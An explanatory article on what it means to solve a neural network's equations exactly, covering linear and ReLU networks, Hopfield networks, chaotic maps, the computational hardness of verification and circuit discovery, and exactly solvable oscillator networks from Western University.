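# Solving a neural network's equations to explain its outputs

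## What it means to solve a network's equations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, its input, into another, its output. It consists of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights (one for each connection), adds up the products, and usually applies a simple function to the sum before passing the result on. One common function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Another, tanh, maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

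In a feedforward network, numbers move through layers of units in one direction. A recurrent network feeds a list of numbers, called its hidden state, back into itself at each time step. A final operation, the readout, turns that state into an output. The weights usually come from training. A program compares the network's outputs on example data with the desired ones, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

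A trained network is already an explicit formula, and anyone with the weights can inspect every step of its calculation, even though people often call neural networks black boxes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as a chain of simple transformations and notes that researchers can record every weight and activation in it. The paper argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Its subject is training, but the point also applies to a trained network. Even the formula of a very large network can be public. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro on a public website (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone with enough disk space can download the model's 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and other adjustable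 numbers), which take up about 5.6 terabytes (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). What, then, would anyone gain by "solving" a function that they can already download and evaluate?

A sum from school algebra illustrates what it means to solve equations. The instruction "add up the whole numbers from 1 to n" fully specifies the result, but following it for n = 100 takes 99 additions to reach 5,050. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result in three operations, whatever the value of n. It also makes it easier to see that doubling n roughly quadruples the sum.

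The equations of a recurrent network give the next state from the present one. To solve them is to find an expression for the state after t steps in which t appears as an ordinary variable, so that one can calculate that state without going through the steps in between. The meaning of solving is less clear for feedforward networks. Their number of layers is fixed, so writing the layers one inside the other already gives a closed expression, though a huge one, and evaluating it is the same as running the network. Researchers who speak of solving a feedforward network want a shorter or more revealing form of that expression.

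### Running, approximating and solving

In *On the presumed superiority of analytical solutions over numerical methods*, the philosophers of science Ardourel and Jebeile define an exact solution as a mathematical object that makes the equation true. Their example is a quantity x that grows at a rate equal to its own size, written dx/dt = x. If x starts at 1, the exact solution is e^t, where e is about 2.718. An approximate solution makes the equation only nearly true, and often only for some values of its variables. For example, 1 + t + t²/2 is close to e^t at t = 0.1 (1.105 compared with 1.1052) but far from it at t = 5 (18.5 compared with about 148). Other approximate solutions hold only on average over many inputs or many networks.

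A numerical method produces numbers rather than a formula. The simplest one, the forward Euler method, advances time in small steps, at each step adding to x its current rate of growth times the length of the step. For dx/dt = x, ten steps of 0.1 take x from 1 to 2.594, while the true value is 2.718. A different starting value generally requires another run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that, strictly speaking, a simulation that breaks continuous equations into steps does not solve them.

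Most neural networks, unlike most systems in physics, are defined by a step-by-step update rather than approximated by one. Some networks do run in continuous time, but for the rest, running the network gives its exact output, apart from rounding error. So nobody needs a solution to find the output for a given input, and if a solution is worth having, it must be for some other reason.

Whether a solution counts as "closed-form" also depends on a choice. A closed form uses a finite number of operations on functions from an accepted list, and Ardourel and Jebeile quote the mathematician Eric Weisstein's remark that the list is rather arbitrary, because one can always name an infinite sum and add it. Someone could likewise define a function called "the state of this network after t steps" and claim to have solved the network, but they would have learned nothing, because nobody knows how the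 new function behaves. A solution helps to the extent that the functions in it are already familiar.

### A network of two units

The smallest useful example has two units, with values a and b, and no curved function. At each step the new a is 0.7a + 0.3b, and the new b is 0.3a + 0.7b. These weights form a matrix, a table of numbers, with the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7).

If the network starts at (1, 0), its state goes to (0.7, 0.3), then (0.58, 0.42), then (0.532, 0.468). The two values seem to be converging to the same number, and a few more steps would support this but not prove it.

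To solve the network, we look for starting states that the update only multiplies by a constant. From (1, 1), each unit's new value is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the state doesn't change. From (1, −1), the new values are 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is the old state times 0.4. These two states are the network's modes, or eigenvectors, and the factors 1 and 0.4 are their eigenvalues.

Any start is a mixture of the two modes. In particular,

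(1, 0) = 0.5 (1, 1) + 0.5 (1, −1).

Because the update consists only of multiplying and adding, it acts on each part of the mixture separately. Every step multiplies the first part by 1 and the second by 0.4. After t steps the state is

0.5 (1, 1) + 0.5 × 0.4^t (1, −1).

For t = 2 this gives 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58 and 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42, the same values as the run, and t = 100 takes no more work. MIT's *Introduction to Eigenvalues*, a chapter of a linear algebra textbook, uses the method to find the hundredth power of a very similar matrix, with eigenvalues 1 and 1/2, without multiplying a hundred matrices.

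The formula shows that the network keeps the average of the two starting values and gradually loses the difference between them. The difference shrinks to 40 per cent of its size at each step, so after six steps it is below half a per cent of its original size. A simulation starting from (1, 0) shows two numbers approaching 0.5. It does not show that every other start with the same average, such as (0, 1) or (0.9, 0.1), ends up in the same place, or that the difference shrinks at the same rate whatever its size. Someone could guess these things from many runs, but the formula proves them for all starts.

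With a tanh around each update, the new a is tanh(0.7a + 0.3b) and the new b is tanh(0.3a + 0.7b). From (1, 0) the network goes to (0.604, 0.291). If we update the modes separately, 0.5 (1, 1) goes to (0.462, 0.462) and 0.5 (1, −1) goes to (0.197, −0.197), which add up to (0.659, 0.265) instead. The method fails because it relied on the whole being the sum of its separately updated parts, and the tanh of a sum is not generally the sum of the tanhs.

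| Steps | Linear network | Same network with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.604, 0.291) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.470, 0.367) |
| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.413, 0.378) |
| 10 | (0.50005, 0.49995) | (0.300, 0.300) |

In the second network, the difference still disappears, but the average now decays slowly towards zero instead of staying constant. The network's state after t steps is an expression with tanhs nested t layers deep, which no standard identity simplifies.

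The linear formula still works as an approximate solution when the tanh network starts near zero, because tanh(x) is almost equal to x for small x. Starting from (0.1, 0), the formula gets the first step right to within about 0.0001. But the errors build up. After a thousand steps, the formula still puts the average at 0.05, while the network's average has fallen to about 0.03.

A small change to a solvable equation often means that familiar functions can no longer express its solution. Ardourel and Jebeile give the example of a weight on a spring, whose motion follows a sine curve. If the spring's stiffness grows steadily with time, the solution requires the Airy function, which cannot be written as a finite combination of the functions taught in school. A network with a nonlinear function in its update can still be solvable, because a change of variables sometimes makes the network linear,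 but nobody has found such a change for most networks.

### Activity and learning

Everything so far concerns activity dynamics, meaning how the values of the units change while the weights stay fixed. Learning dynamics, meaning how the weights change during training, follow different equations, and one set can be simple while the other is complicated. For example, a chain of two units can have the output v × w × x, where x is the input and v and w are weights. With the weights fixed, doubling the input doubles the output. But how training changes v depends on the current value of w, and vice versa, so the equations of learning are nonlinear. Simon and colleagues describe deep linear networks, which are longer chains of this kind, as linear in the data but nonlinear in the parameters.

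The phrase "exact solution" appears in research on both training and activity. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), for example, solves the equations that describe how deep linear networks acquire their weights during training. The question of why a trained network gave a particular output for a particular input is about its activity.

### What a solution may offer

Researchers hope that a solution will hold for all inputs and let them predict outputs without running the network, trace an output to its causes, and design new behaviour. A solution may do some of these things without the others.

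Prediction is the most obvious use of an exact solution but perhaps the least valuable for networks, since running a network already gives the right answer. An exact solution also doesn't guarantee usable predictions. Ardourel and Jebeile give the example of several bodies, such as a sun and planets, pulling on one another by gravity. Karl Sundman in the 1900s and Qiudong Wang in 1991 found exact solutions to this problem as infinite sums. The sums converge so slowly that millions of terms cover only a trivial stretch of time, and physicists still compute the orbits step by step.

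When the possible inputs are endless, no number of runs can cover them all. In the linear two-unit network, neither value can exceed the larger of the two starting values, whatever those are. The formula proves this, while a million simulations would only make it likely. Ardourel and Jebeile grant that this generality may help to explain a system, but they agree with the philosopher Paul Humphreys that losing it matters little when the task is to predict one specific case. Safety questions often concern every possible case, because the aim is to learn whether a system ever does a certain thing.

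Tracing an output to its causes means finding how much each part of the input contributed. Suppose that the two-unit network adds a new input to its state at every step. The present state is then a sum with one term for each past input, each changed by a known amount since it arrived. An input of (1, 0) from five steps ago now contributes 0.505 to the first unit and 0.495 to the second, so the state retains almost no information about which unit received it. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a recurrent network for text on this principle. Its weights change with the current input, but it has no explicit curved functions, so they could compute exactly what each input had contributed to a prediction. If a network applies a tanh at each step, the contributions no longer simply add up, and dividing the output among the inputs requires a further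 rule that somebody has to choose and defend.

An engineer can also start from the desired behaviour and work out the weights. If the rows of the matrix are (p, q) and (q, p), the eigenvalues are p + q for the average and p − q for the difference. To preserve the difference and let the average fade, the engineer can set p + q = 0.4 and p − q = 1, which gives p = 0.7 and q = −0.3. This only requires flipping the sign of the cross-connections, without any training. The same kind of planning is possible in larger networks. *An exact mathematical description of computation with transient spatiotemporal dynamics* (Budzinski, Busch and colleagues, 2023) reports logic gates, short-term memory and secure message passing in a network with a closed-form solution. *Exact expression for maximum Lyapunov exponent during transients* (Powanwe, Liboni and colleagues, 2026) uses the solution of a related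 network to choose starting states that keep the network's activity varied for longer.

Both of those papers come from a group at Western University in Canada that has made the boldest public claim for the approach. In January 2025 the university announced that its researchers had found a way to understand exactly how neural networks make decisions. The announcement mentioned Siri, ChatGPT, medical imaging and self-driving cars, but the group had solved a much smaller network, which they had designed to divide pictures into objects. Lyle Muller, the mathematician who leads the group, said that solving the equations lets researchers "open the black box" and see "precisely how the network does what it does". *Image segmentation with traveling waves in an exactly solvable recurrent neural network* (Liboni, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the announcement, claims "complete interpretability"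 based on a formula that, like the one for two units, is a sum of modes.

That claim assumes that anyone who has solved a network's equations understands how the network reaches its output. It also suggests that what worked for one specially built network is informative about neural networks in general. The assumption looks obvious for a network with two linear units, but adding a tanh is enough to put the generalization in doubt.

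## Which networks have an exact solution

A network that contains a curved function can sometimes still be solved exactly. The two-unit example applied tanh at every step and fed the result back into the network, so each step distorted the result of the one before. A curved function that acts only once, at the end, is much easier to handle. A function made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU, allows a different kind of formula. The table lists five kinds of network, roughly from easiest to hardest to solve.

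| Kind of network | What one can write down | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The state after any number of steps, as a sum of modes | Finding the eigenvalues, once |
| Linear recurrence with a nonlinear readout | The same formula, followed by the readout | The readout can be as complicated as any feedforward network |
| Feedforward with ReLUs | One linear formula for each region of inputs | The number of regions can double with every layer |
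| Hopfield network with symmetric weights | A quantity that falls until the network settles | No formula for the path or the final state |
| Other nonlinear recurrent networks | Usually only the update rule | Running the network step by step |

### Linear networks

In a linear recurrent network, the new state is a matrix A times the old state plus a matrix B times the current input. If the network starts at zero and receives the inputs u1, u2 and so on, its state after three steps is

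B u3 + A B u2 + A^2 B u1,

and longer sequences follow the same pattern. An input that arrived j steps ago has since passed through A j times, which multiplies each of its modes by λ^j, where λ is the mode's eigenvalue. A network of a thousand units therefore behaves like a thousand separate one-unit networks, followed by a fixed change of coordinates.

Eigenvalues can be complex even when all the weights are real. For example, if the new a is −b and the new b is a, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). The eigenvalues are i and −i. The size of an eigenvalue determines how much its mode grows or decays at each step, and its angle determines how far the mode rotates.

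Some matrices do not have enough modes. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has only one, (1, 0). From a start of (a, b), its state after t steps is (a + tb, b). This formula is still exact, but it contains a factor of t. Such matrices are rare. Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023) note in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can remove the problem.

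Even these solutions are exact only up to the precision of the network's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a network with N units are the roots of a polynomial of degree N, and no general formula using only arithmetic and radicals gives those roots when N is five or more. A computer has to approximate them, which it can do to any desired precision. The amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of N, but one calculation works for all inputs and all times.

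Some recurrent layers in language models are linear in their state but use a different matrix at each step, depending on the current input, as the text network of Foerster and colleagues does. The modes of one matrix are then generally not the modes of the next, so no factor λ^t appears, and the solution is a sum of long matrix products. A parallel computer can calculate these products quickly because it can group the multiplications in any way. To multiply 1,024 matrices, it can first multiply 512 pairs at once, then 256 pairs of the results, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (an RNN is a recurrent neural network), proved that for every network of this type the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This solution is weaker than a sum of modes because the expression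 gets longer with every input, but it is exact and avoids computing the states one after another.

### Linear recurrence with a nonlinear readout

A network with a linear recurrence and a nonlinear readout also has an exact solution, because the formula for the state still holds and can be substituted into the readout. In the linear two-unit network that starts at (1, 0), the difference between the units, a − b, is 0.4^t after t steps. If the readout is ReLU(a − b − 0.1), the output is exactly ReLU(0.4^t − 0.1), which is 0.9, 0.3, 0.06 and then zero at every later step.

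A recurrent network can model complex interactions without nonlinear functions inside the recurrence, though Orvieto and colleagues write that researchers had widely thought otherwise. They proved that, for sequences of limited length, a linear recurrence followed by a feedforward network with one hidden layer can approximate, as closely as one likes, any rule that turns an input sequence into an output sequence, provided that each output depends only on the inputs so far and does not vary too sharply with them.

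The proof has two parts. In the first, the recurrence stores the whole input sequence. For example, if two modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 both receive the input 3 and then the input 2, their values are 0.9 × 3 + 2 = 4.7 and 0.5 × 3 + 2 = 3.5. The difference, 1.2, is 0.4 times the first input, so the first input was 3 and the second was 4.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 2. With more modes, the same kind of calculation recovers more inputs, as long as all the eigenvalues differ. In the second part, the readout computes the desired output from this stored sequence. A network with one hidden layer can do this because, with enough units, it can approximate any sufficiently smooth function.

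The number of modes has to match the number of independent values in the input. For unstructured data, that means one mode for every number in the sequence. For a sequence of length L and an error of ε, a readout with on the order of L/ε² hidden units is enough, so halving the error quadruples that number.

Recovering the inputs can also be very sensitive to error. With eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.89, the first input equals the difference between the modes divided by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in one mode becomes an error of 1 in the input. For real eigenvalues, this sensitivity grows exponentially with the number of modes. Complex eigenvalues spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 avoid it completely, and the recurrence then computes a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies.

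In practice, fewer modes can be enough. Orvieto and colleagues fed pictures of handwritten digits, one pixel at a time, into a trained linear recurrence with 256 units, and could reconstruct all 784 pixels almost perfectly from its final state. They also trained a recurrence of 128 units, with a readout of 256 hidden units, to imitate a nonlinear model of protein signalling over 2,048 time steps. The trained network matched the model closely, with nearly the same error on new inputs as on the training data.

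The theorem makes solvability compatible with almost any behaviour, but it also makes a solution of the recurrence less useful as an explanation. In the construction used for the proof, the state is only a re-encoded copy of the input, so its formula is complete but would be the same whether the network was summing numbers or diagnosing a disease. Everything specific to the task happens in the readout, which the sum of modes does not cover. A trained recurrence may contribute more to the task, for instance by letting irrelevant inputs fade, but how much it contributes has to be determined separately for each network.

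Universality also depends on letting the network grow with the sequence, but a real network has a fixed number of units. *Olmo Hybrid*, a 2026 paper on language models that combine two designs, gives this fixed size as the reason recurrent networks, linear or not, struggle to copy or recall earlier text. It also reports that, under standard conjectures, some early linear designs cannot keep track of a changing state.

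### Networks of ReLUs

For a given input x, each ReLU in a feedforward network multiplies the number it receives by 1 or 0. Once we know this pattern of ones and zeros, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition, so the weight matrices combine into a single matrix W and a single list of constants b, and the network's output is exactly Wx + b. The same formula holds for all inputs with the same pattern. These inputs form a linear region, which has flat sides because each ReLU switches where a linear expression crosses zero.

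Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, wrote a program called OpenBox that calculates these formulas. They tried it on small networks that distinguished ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in 28-by-28-pixel pictures. The linear formulas give the networks' scores, which a final function turns into probabilities. The numbers in W show how strongly each pixel counts for or against a class. For boots, these numbers highlighted the ankle and the heel. On a sample of 600 pictures for each task, the formulas gave the same predictions as the networks. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each input, gave very different predictions from the network's for coats and pullovers.

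The exact formulas were not always easy to read. Those for the network for coats and pullovers had cluttered coefficients. Chu and colleagues got clearer ones by training another network under constraints that kept weights from being negative and pushed many of them to zero. This lowered accuracy on new pictures only slightly, from 86.8 to 86.7 per cent, but the clearer formulas describe the new network, not the original.

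The complete solution of a ReLU network is a list of all its regions, each with its formula. N ReLUs can produce at most 2^N patterns. The two picture networks had ten ReLUs each, which allows 1,024 patterns, but Chu and colleagues counted 78 in one and 23 in the other. In a network with 22 ReLUs that classified points in a plane, they counted 266 out of a possible 4.2 million. They attribute the low counts to later layers' dependence on earlier ones.

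Another reason, probably a more important one, is that OpenBox collects only the patterns that occur in the training examples. The first hidden layer of the picture networks has eight units connected to 784 pixels. If the pixels could take any value, these eight units alone could almost certainly form all 256 on-off patterns. The short lists therefore cover only the kinds of picture used in training, and an unusual picture may fall into a region that is not listed. OpenBox can work out the formula for that region when the picture arrives, but knowing in advance how the network treats every possible input requires the whole list.

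That list can be enormous. The tent map is a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 whose graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Two ReLUs are enough to produce it:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

Below 1/2, the second ReLU gives zero and the output is 2x. Above 1/2, both ReLUs are active and the output is 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. A second layer can apply the same function to this output. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first layer's output covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the second layer produces a complete tent. It produces another as x goes from 1/2 to 1. The graph now has four straight pieces, and each further layer doubles the number. L layers give 2^L pieces, which is 1,024 for ten layers and 1,073,741,824 for thirty, although the thirty-layer network has only 60 ReLUs.

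Yet this network also has a very short solution. After L layers, the output is twice the distance from 2^(L−1) x to the nearest whole number. For ten layers and x = 0.3, we get 512 × 0.3 = 153.6, which is 0.4 away from 154, so the output is 0.8. Listing the regions also gives a solution, but a much longer one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler example, a network with two ReLUs that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This network has two regions, but its output is x in both.

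The number of regions is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a network's behaviour is. The tent network has a short formula because all its layers are identical and fit together perfectly. Training doesn't guarantee that a network will have a short formula, and no general method is known for finding one if it exists. For a small trained network, going through all the regions one by one can still be practical.

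### Hopfield networks

We can sometimes prove where a network's activity must end up without having a formula for the activity. The best-known example is a recurrent network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Each unit is either +1 or −1. The weight between two units is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. The units update one at a time. To update a unit, we multiply the value of each other unit by the weight between the two, then add up the results and call the total h. The unit becomes +1 if h is positive, becomes −1 if h is negative, and stays the same if h is zero.

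Hopfield defined the network's energy as the sum, over all pairs of units, of the product of their two values and the weight between them, with the sign reversed. When a unit flips, only the terms for pairs that include it change. Its value had the opposite sign to h before the flip, so the total of these terms goes from +|h| to −|h|. Every flip therefore lowers the energy by 2|h|, and the network can never return to an earlier state. Since it has only finitely many states, it must eventually stop flipping.

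The energy can also limit how many flips the network needs to settle. A network of 100 units has 4,950 pairs. If every weight is +1 or −1, the energy lies between −4,950 and 4,950 and each flip lowers it by at least 2, so the network settles after at most 4,950 flips. If the weights differ greatly in size, this argument gives a much weaker limit.

However, the energy does not determine which final state the network reaches. Two units joined by a weight of 1 and starting at (1, −1) settle at (−1, −1) if the first unit updates first, and at (1, 1) if the second does. Both final states have the same energy. In larger networks with many low-energy states, the usual way to find out where a given starting state leads is to run the network.

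The proof also fails when the weights are not symmetric. Suppose the first unit copies the second, and the second takes the opposite of the first. If they update in turn, the network cycles endlessly through (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Most trained recurrent networks do not have symmetric weights, so the proof does not apply to them.

### Other nonlinear recurrent networks

Most recurrent networks with a nonlinear function in the update, including the two-unit tanh network, have no known closed form, though this might only be because nobody has looked hard enough. One exception is the tent network, which we can treat as recurrent, with its layers as time steps, because all the layers have the same weights.

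Merrill and colleagues give a reason to think the difficulty is real. They proved that some nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that, according to a widely held conjecture, parallel computing cannot speed up much. Even with a huge number of processors, solving these problems would take far more successive rounds than any fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. A formula such as a sum of modes would allow a large speedup, because processors can calculate its terms at the same time. If the conjecture is true, these networks have no such formula.

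This result assumes that the numbers in the network can have more digits when the input is longer. If the number of digits is only proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, the gap is smaller. For inputs of 64,000 to a million words or word pieces, Merrill and colleagues estimate about 16 to 20 rounds for networks whose rounds grow with the logarithm. They estimate 256 to 400 if the rounds grow with the square of the logarithm, as nonlinear recurrent networks probably require, which is still far fewer rounds than there are words or word pieces.

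They also trained several networks on a task that suits step-by-step processing. The network reads a list of one-way links between points and decides whether a path leads from one point to another. The training examples had up to 100 points. All the networks did well on new examples of that size, but on examples with up to 300 points, only the nonlinear recurrent network remained almost perfect, and the linear ones became much worse. This result agrees with the theory, although a failure in training does not prove that a network is incapable of a task. The result also suggests that ordinary training can produce the kind of network that is hard to shorten.

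### Networks that can run any program

In 1995, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published a proof that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory and can run any program. Merrill and colleagues give a version of the proof for ReLUs, in which a single number in the hidden state holds a whole stack of symbols.

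One way to do this is to write the stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 3 for each 1 and the digit 1 for each 0. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To put another 1 on top, the network divides by 4 and adds 3/4, which gives 0.953125. To take it off again, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3. The number is at least 3/4 when the top symbol is 1 and below 1/2 when it is 0, so two ReLUs can read the top symbol without error. Two such stacks can serve as the memory of a Turing machine, one for everything to the left of its current position and the other for everything to the right.

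Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Someone could build a recurrent network that runs a given program and turns on a particular unit when the program stops. A method that could always tell whether a unit will ever turn on would therefore also decide whether any program stops, so no such method can exist. It follows that no general method can work out the long-run behaviour of every recurrent network. This does not rule out solutions for particular networks or for whole families, such as linear ones.

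The proof requires unlimited precision and unlimited time. Every symbol added to a stack takes up two more binary digits, but a real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. A network with a fixed number of digits has finitely many states, so without new input it must eventually repeat one and then loop. In principle, we can find its long-run behaviour by running it until this happens. But 300 units of 16 bits each have 2^4,800 possible states, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Determining the long-run behaviour is therefore no longer impossible, but it is impractical, at least for a method that relies on checking states. If we only need the output after a fixed number of steps, we can always run the network.

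### A formula for chaos

Even when a nonlinear recurrence has a closed form, the formula may not help much with prediction. The logistic map is a standard example. It updates a single number between 0 and 1 by the rule

new x = 4x(1 − x).

Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and then 0.0225. The values continue to jump around without any visible pattern. But the state after n steps has an exact formula:

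x after n steps = sin²(2^n θ), where θ = arcsin √x0 and x0 is the starting value.

We can see why by writing x as sin²θ. Then 1 − x is cos²θ, and 4x(1 − x) is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ) by a standard identity. Each step therefore doubles the angle. This change of variables, of the kind mentioned earlier, makes a nonlinear update linear.

Each step also doubles any error in the angle. If we know the starting angle to within a billionth of a radian, then after 30 steps the uncertainty grows by a factor of 2^30, to more than one radian. The sine squared goes through its whole range in about one and a half radians, so the forecast is almost worthless. The formula has the same problem as running the map, because both need about one more binary digit of the starting value for each further step. To forecast the state after 100 steps, we would need to know the starting value to more than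 30 decimal places.

Still, the formula shows exactly why prediction fails and how fast. It can also be used to find exceptional starting points, such as 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 120 degrees, which has the same sine, so the state stays at 0.75. A state that starts slightly above or below 0.75 will drift away.

### How hard the questions are in the worst case

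A feedforward ReLU network has no long-run behavior to solve for, and we can always write its output as a list of formulas. But the list may be too long to search. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any permitted input can produce a certain forbidden output is NP-complete. For such problems, it is easy to check a proposed answer (here, by running the network on the input), but no known method is guaranteed to find one in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, which is the conjecture that P is not equal to NP.

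The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and asks whether one can make all the conditions true at once. Katz and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a network. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x expresses the opposite of x. For each condition with the inputs p, q and r, the network computes

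1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output adds up the results. With n conditions, the output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A further group of ReLUs keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Anyone who could quickly determine which outputs are possible for any ReLU network could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

A similar argument applies to finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a certain behaviour. Add one more ReLU to the network above, which subtracts n − 1 from the output. For inputs of 0 and 1, this ReLU is active only when the puzzle is solved. To know whether leaving it out of the circuit could ever change the result, we need to know whether the puzzle has a solution. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many versions of the problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit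 Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They found that many are intractable in the worst case, some even when an approximate answer would do, but that more modest versions are manageable.

These results assume that P is different from NP, which remains unproved. Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, supported a stronger conclusion. OpenAI then published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential of this kind, but still far too fast to show that P equals NP. Fortnow adds that consequences of the hypothesis may still be true without its support. Verifying a ReLU network is still NP-complete, but nobody can now cite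 the hypothesis to argue that it must take exponential time.

The refutation makes no practical difference to verification either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

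### Worst cases and trained networks

All these results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct. A trained network may have little in common with one that encodes a logic puzzle, so a method that fails on such puzzles may still work well on trained networks.

Katz and colleagues provided some of the early evidence for this with Reluplex, a program that looks for an input that violates a given requirement. It treats the network as a set of linear equations for as long as it can, and considers the two states of a ReLU separately only when it has to. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination of ReLU states separately could have meant up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

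In the main tests, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 questions and ran out of time on the other five. The most demanding requirement took about 1.5 million case distinctions across 41 networks, and no search had to fix the states of more than 69 ReLUs at once. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table the network was supposed to reproduce.

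These networks were small. Reluplex could show that small changes to a particular input would not alter the advice, but Katz and colleagues proved a comparable property for all inputs at once only on even smaller networks. Later programs can verify much larger networks, although the worst case is as hard as before.

Circuit finding has developed in a similar way. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it examines, which makes it practical even for large models. Unless P equals NP, no method this fast can solve the hard versions of the problem for every network. A researcher who uses it therefore gets a circuit without a guarantee that it is correct, and then has to test whether it accounts for the model's behaviour.

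## Networks designed so that their equations can be solved

A designer can avoid the hard cases by choosing equations that have a solution and then looking for useful tasks the network can perform. Lyle Muller's group at Western University works this way. Its networks combine a linear recurrence with a nonlinear readout, which always gives an exact solution. Their units hold complex numbers.

### A ring of complex-valued units

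One can picture a complex number as an arrow on a flat surface. The arrow's length is the number's amplitude, and its angle is the phase. Multiplying by i turns the arrow 90 degrees. A unit that holds a complex number can therefore represent a rhythm, where the amplitude is the rhythm's strength and the phase is its position in the cycle.

Budzinski and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Communications Physics* in 2024, placed N such units on a ring. The network runs in continuous time and obeys the equation

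dx/dt = (iωI + K)x.

Here x is the list of the units' values, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The term iω makes every unit rotate at the same frequency, 10 cycles per second in the paper. The matrix K = ε e^(−iφ) A describes the connections. A contains the weights, which fall in proportion to the distance between two units on the ring, and ε sets their overall strength. The phase delay φ turns every signal between units by a fixed angle.

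The solution is

x(t) = e^(iωt) e^(Kt) x(0).

The matrix e^(Kt) multiplies each mode of K by e^(λt), where λ is the mode's eigenvalue, so the solution is again a sum of modes. Every unit on the ring has the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, so the modes are waves with a whole number of crests around the ring. A short formula gives their eigenvalues, so there is no need to approximate the roots of K's characteristic polynomial.

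The readout divides the ring into groups of neighbouring units and measures how well the phases in each group agree. It sets the length of every arrow to 1, averages the arrows, and takes the length of the average, R. For two units, R is 1 if their phases are equal, 0.71 if they are 90 degrees apart, and 0 if they are opposite. An output unit turns on when R for its group exceeds a threshold. The whole computation fits on one line:

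output of group k = Θ(R_k(e^(iωt) e^(Kt) x(0)) − threshold),

where Θ gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones.

Muller's group also describes this linear network as a system of nonlinear oscillators. In the Kuramoto model, a standard model of synchronization, each oscillator has only a phase, ψ, and the others pull on it in proportion to the sine of the difference between their phases. Powanwe and colleagues start from a version in which the pull is sin θ − i cos θ, or −i e^(iθ), where θ is the phase difference minus the delay. Because the exponential of a difference is a product of exponentials, substituting x = e^(iψ) gives the linear equation above. A similar change of variables solves the logistic map.

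The substitution works only because of the added cosine term, but that term also makes ψ complex, so each unit has an amplitude that can grow or shrink. Ordinary Kuramoto oscillators have a fixed amplitude, so the solution does not apply to the standard Kuramoto model.

### Working backwards from a chosen state

To reach a target state χ after τ seconds, the network must now be in the state

e^(−iωτ) e^(−Kτ) χ.

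A program can calculate this state, subtract the network's current state from it, and apply the difference as an input. In one example, Budzinski and colleagues started with scattered phases and chose an input that brought a group of neighbouring units into phase four seconds later, while the other units remained scattered. Physicists call this pattern a chimera state.

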